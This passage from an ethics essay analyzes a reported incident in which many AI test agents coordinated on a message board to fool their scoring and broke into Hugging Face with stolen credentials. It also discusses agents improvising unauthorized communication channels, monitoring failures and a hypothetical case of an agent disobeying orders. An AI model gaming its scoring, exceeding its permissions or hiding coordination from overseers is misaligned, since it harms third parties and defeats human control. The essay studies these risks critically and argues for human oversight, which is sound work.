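OpenAI and some of the agents used the word "collective", but a collective in Collins's sense requires more than working together. Before July 8, the agents were a combination, because each was trying to pass its own task. They probably became a coalition during July 9, when many of them were openly looking for a general way to fool the scoring and were adjusting to one another's work. They would not have been a coalition if each still wanted only to pass its own task, like Collins's bankers, who each want their own bank to survive. Some agents gave up their own tasks, which is evidence that they wanted more than that, but weaker evidence if they thought those tasks were lost.

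It is less clear that the agents ever became a collective, meaning a group with a decision procedure open to moral considerations. Small teams came close. The agent that announced a countdown was following its team's rules, though it could have acted sooner by ignoring them, and the email veto stopped an action for a moral reason. But there is no sign that the agents used any such procedure to decide on the attack. Hundreds switched to it within hours of one agent posting a working method. The attack therefore looks like the work of a coalition that contained a few short-lived collectives.

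This classification doesn't excuse any member. If the agents were moral agents, each had its own duty not to break into Hugging Face, whatever kind of group it belonged to.

### What the agents that stayed out could have done

Suppose the AI agents were moral agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in these tests, and those that never found the board could not have had a duty to do anything about the attack. An agent that had read about the attack and stayed out fulfilled its duty not to take part, but it might also have had a duty to help prevent the attack.

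An agent with doubts could have objected on the board with one message, and the email case shows that a veto sometimes worked. A single objection might well have failed to stop the attack, since many of the agents already knew that the attack was out of bounds. But it would have shown any others with doubts that they were not alone, and the attack depended partly on a few coordinators, who might have stopped.

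An agent could also have tried to tell a human. This did not need several agents, as the hospital rescue did, because one warning might have been enough. There was time, since more than two days passed between the first message on the board and the first successful intrusion. But the agents may have had no legitimate way to give a warning. The email account that one of them found belonged to somebody else. A worried agent could still have looked for a way, but Wijk and colleagues found that none did. If there was no legitimate way, the agents had no duty to warn anyone, and the fault lies with the people who set up the test without one.

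### The case against teaching agents to organize

The incident supports an objection to giving AI agents collectivization duties. To form a collective, agents must be able to find one another, agree on a plan and carry it out, and they can use the same abilities to do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as risks. Training that reduces miscoordination may make collusion easier.

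There is some evidence that this happened. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training led some of them to improvise their own channels when the tool wasn't available. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept to themselves, became much more common.

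Agents may also share a mistaken view of what counts as harm. Suppose the grid operator has told all three stores to hold their charge because a crew is repairing a line, and releasing power could kill someone. An agent that mistakes this for an ordinary order to save power might think it should organize the others to override it. If each agent makes this mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three will make it about 3 times in 10,000. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, this will happen 1 time in 100, over 30 times as often. Each agent may also take the others' agreement as confirmation.

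The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that the agents' abilities were dangerous than that they shared a moral error. The agents shared a false belief about the scoring, but many understood that the attack was wrong or out of bounds. Some had come to treat one another's conduct as permission. One continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another noted that no hold on the board prohibited using some stolen credentials, and apparently concluded that it was free to try them.

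A defender of collectivization duties can fairly point out that the agents already knew how to organize but lacked a disposition to organize against the attack, which the duty would supply. But training agents to organize against harm would probably strengthen the same abilities, and developers can't be sure that agents will use them only against real harms. Better instructions may help. In a test that OpenAI ran after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that the company uses in its products. With tens of thousands of agents running, though, a few may still misbehave, and the main board began with a message from a single agent.

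### Alerting humans and working in the open

A more modest duty avoids much of this danger. Agents could meet it by alerting humans and coordinating only through channels that humans can see. Collins's conditions support this limit, because under them agents have a duty to coordinate only if no other group is better placed to act. People who can shut down a test are usually better placed than the agents in it, so an agent should tell them before organizing anyone else.

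Agents that need to work together can do so openly. In an experiment described on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave them a shared forum and asked them to review one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The experiment shows that developers can give agents a place to coordinate, but it doesn't show that agents will always stay within it.

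Developers' guidance partly fits this more modest duty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return. But Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. Even when Claude directs other copies of itself, it should treat what they send back as information, not orders. An agent that followed this guidance would not have accepted an assignment merely because it appeared on the board. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident its reasons are good, since its values or beliefs may be mistaken. This directly addresses the danger of shared error, but the document covers general-access models, while the attack came mostly from an internal research model. OpenAI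 plans to train its models to resist manipulation by other agents over unverified channels.

An agent's warning can prevent harm only if humans pay attention to it. According to OpenAI, by late May one of its teams had noticed agents using an earlier message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test in which agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI paused its cyber tests in early July after finding that agents had compromised one of its systems, then resumed them on July 7. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand the significance of the agents' communication. The company detected the later activity only on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Staff might have responded to an agent's warning on July 9 as they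 had to the June alert.

Humans may also fail to look at a channel they can see. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a separate episode in which OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On the main board in July, the agents sent almost ten messages and files a minute on average, too many for a person to follow. Other AI systems have to do most of the monitoring, and they may be too lenient, as the investigators feared their own were.

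OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. If the staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been early enough to prevent the breach if the team had acted.

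### Ten minutes on the grid

The same response times would be too slow to help the hospital. If A raised an alert when the fault occurred and nobody read it for 30 minutes, the hospital would already have been without power for 20 minutes. A control room may respond much faster than a research company, but at night there may be nobody to respond. So the more modest duty fails in this case if it requires agents to alert humans and then wait for an answer.

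A can instead send the alert and start coordinating at the same time. It already has permission to release power and post offers, and it needs only one confirmation, so a responsiveness duty is enough. An operator who reads the alert can see what the agents are doing and tell them to stop, and an unnecessary release wastes only a little charge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission for what they did, and telling them to stop could not undo it.

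The case is harder when A lacks permission. Suppose A's company has told it not to release any power tonight, C's store is out of order, and nobody answers the alert, so the hospital will lose power unless A disobeys. A person in A's place should probably disobey, but a developer has to choose a rule for every agent of this design, including those that misunderstand their situation. If disobeying when it is justified saves 100 units of value and disobeying by mistake loses 300, a rule that allows it does more good than harm only if the agents are right more than 75% of the times they disobey. If a mistake loses 10,000 units because it could kill a repair crew, they must be right more than 99% of the time.

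Until developers have good evidence that their agents are that reliable, they have reason to forbid this kind of disobedience, even though the hospital will sometimes lose power when an agent could have prevented it. The companies can make such outages less likely by giving their agents standing permission to release a limited amount of power whenever a hospital is about to lose its supply. The permission should not apply when the grid operator has ordered a hold for repairs, and the agents should have a reliable way to check for such an order before they act.
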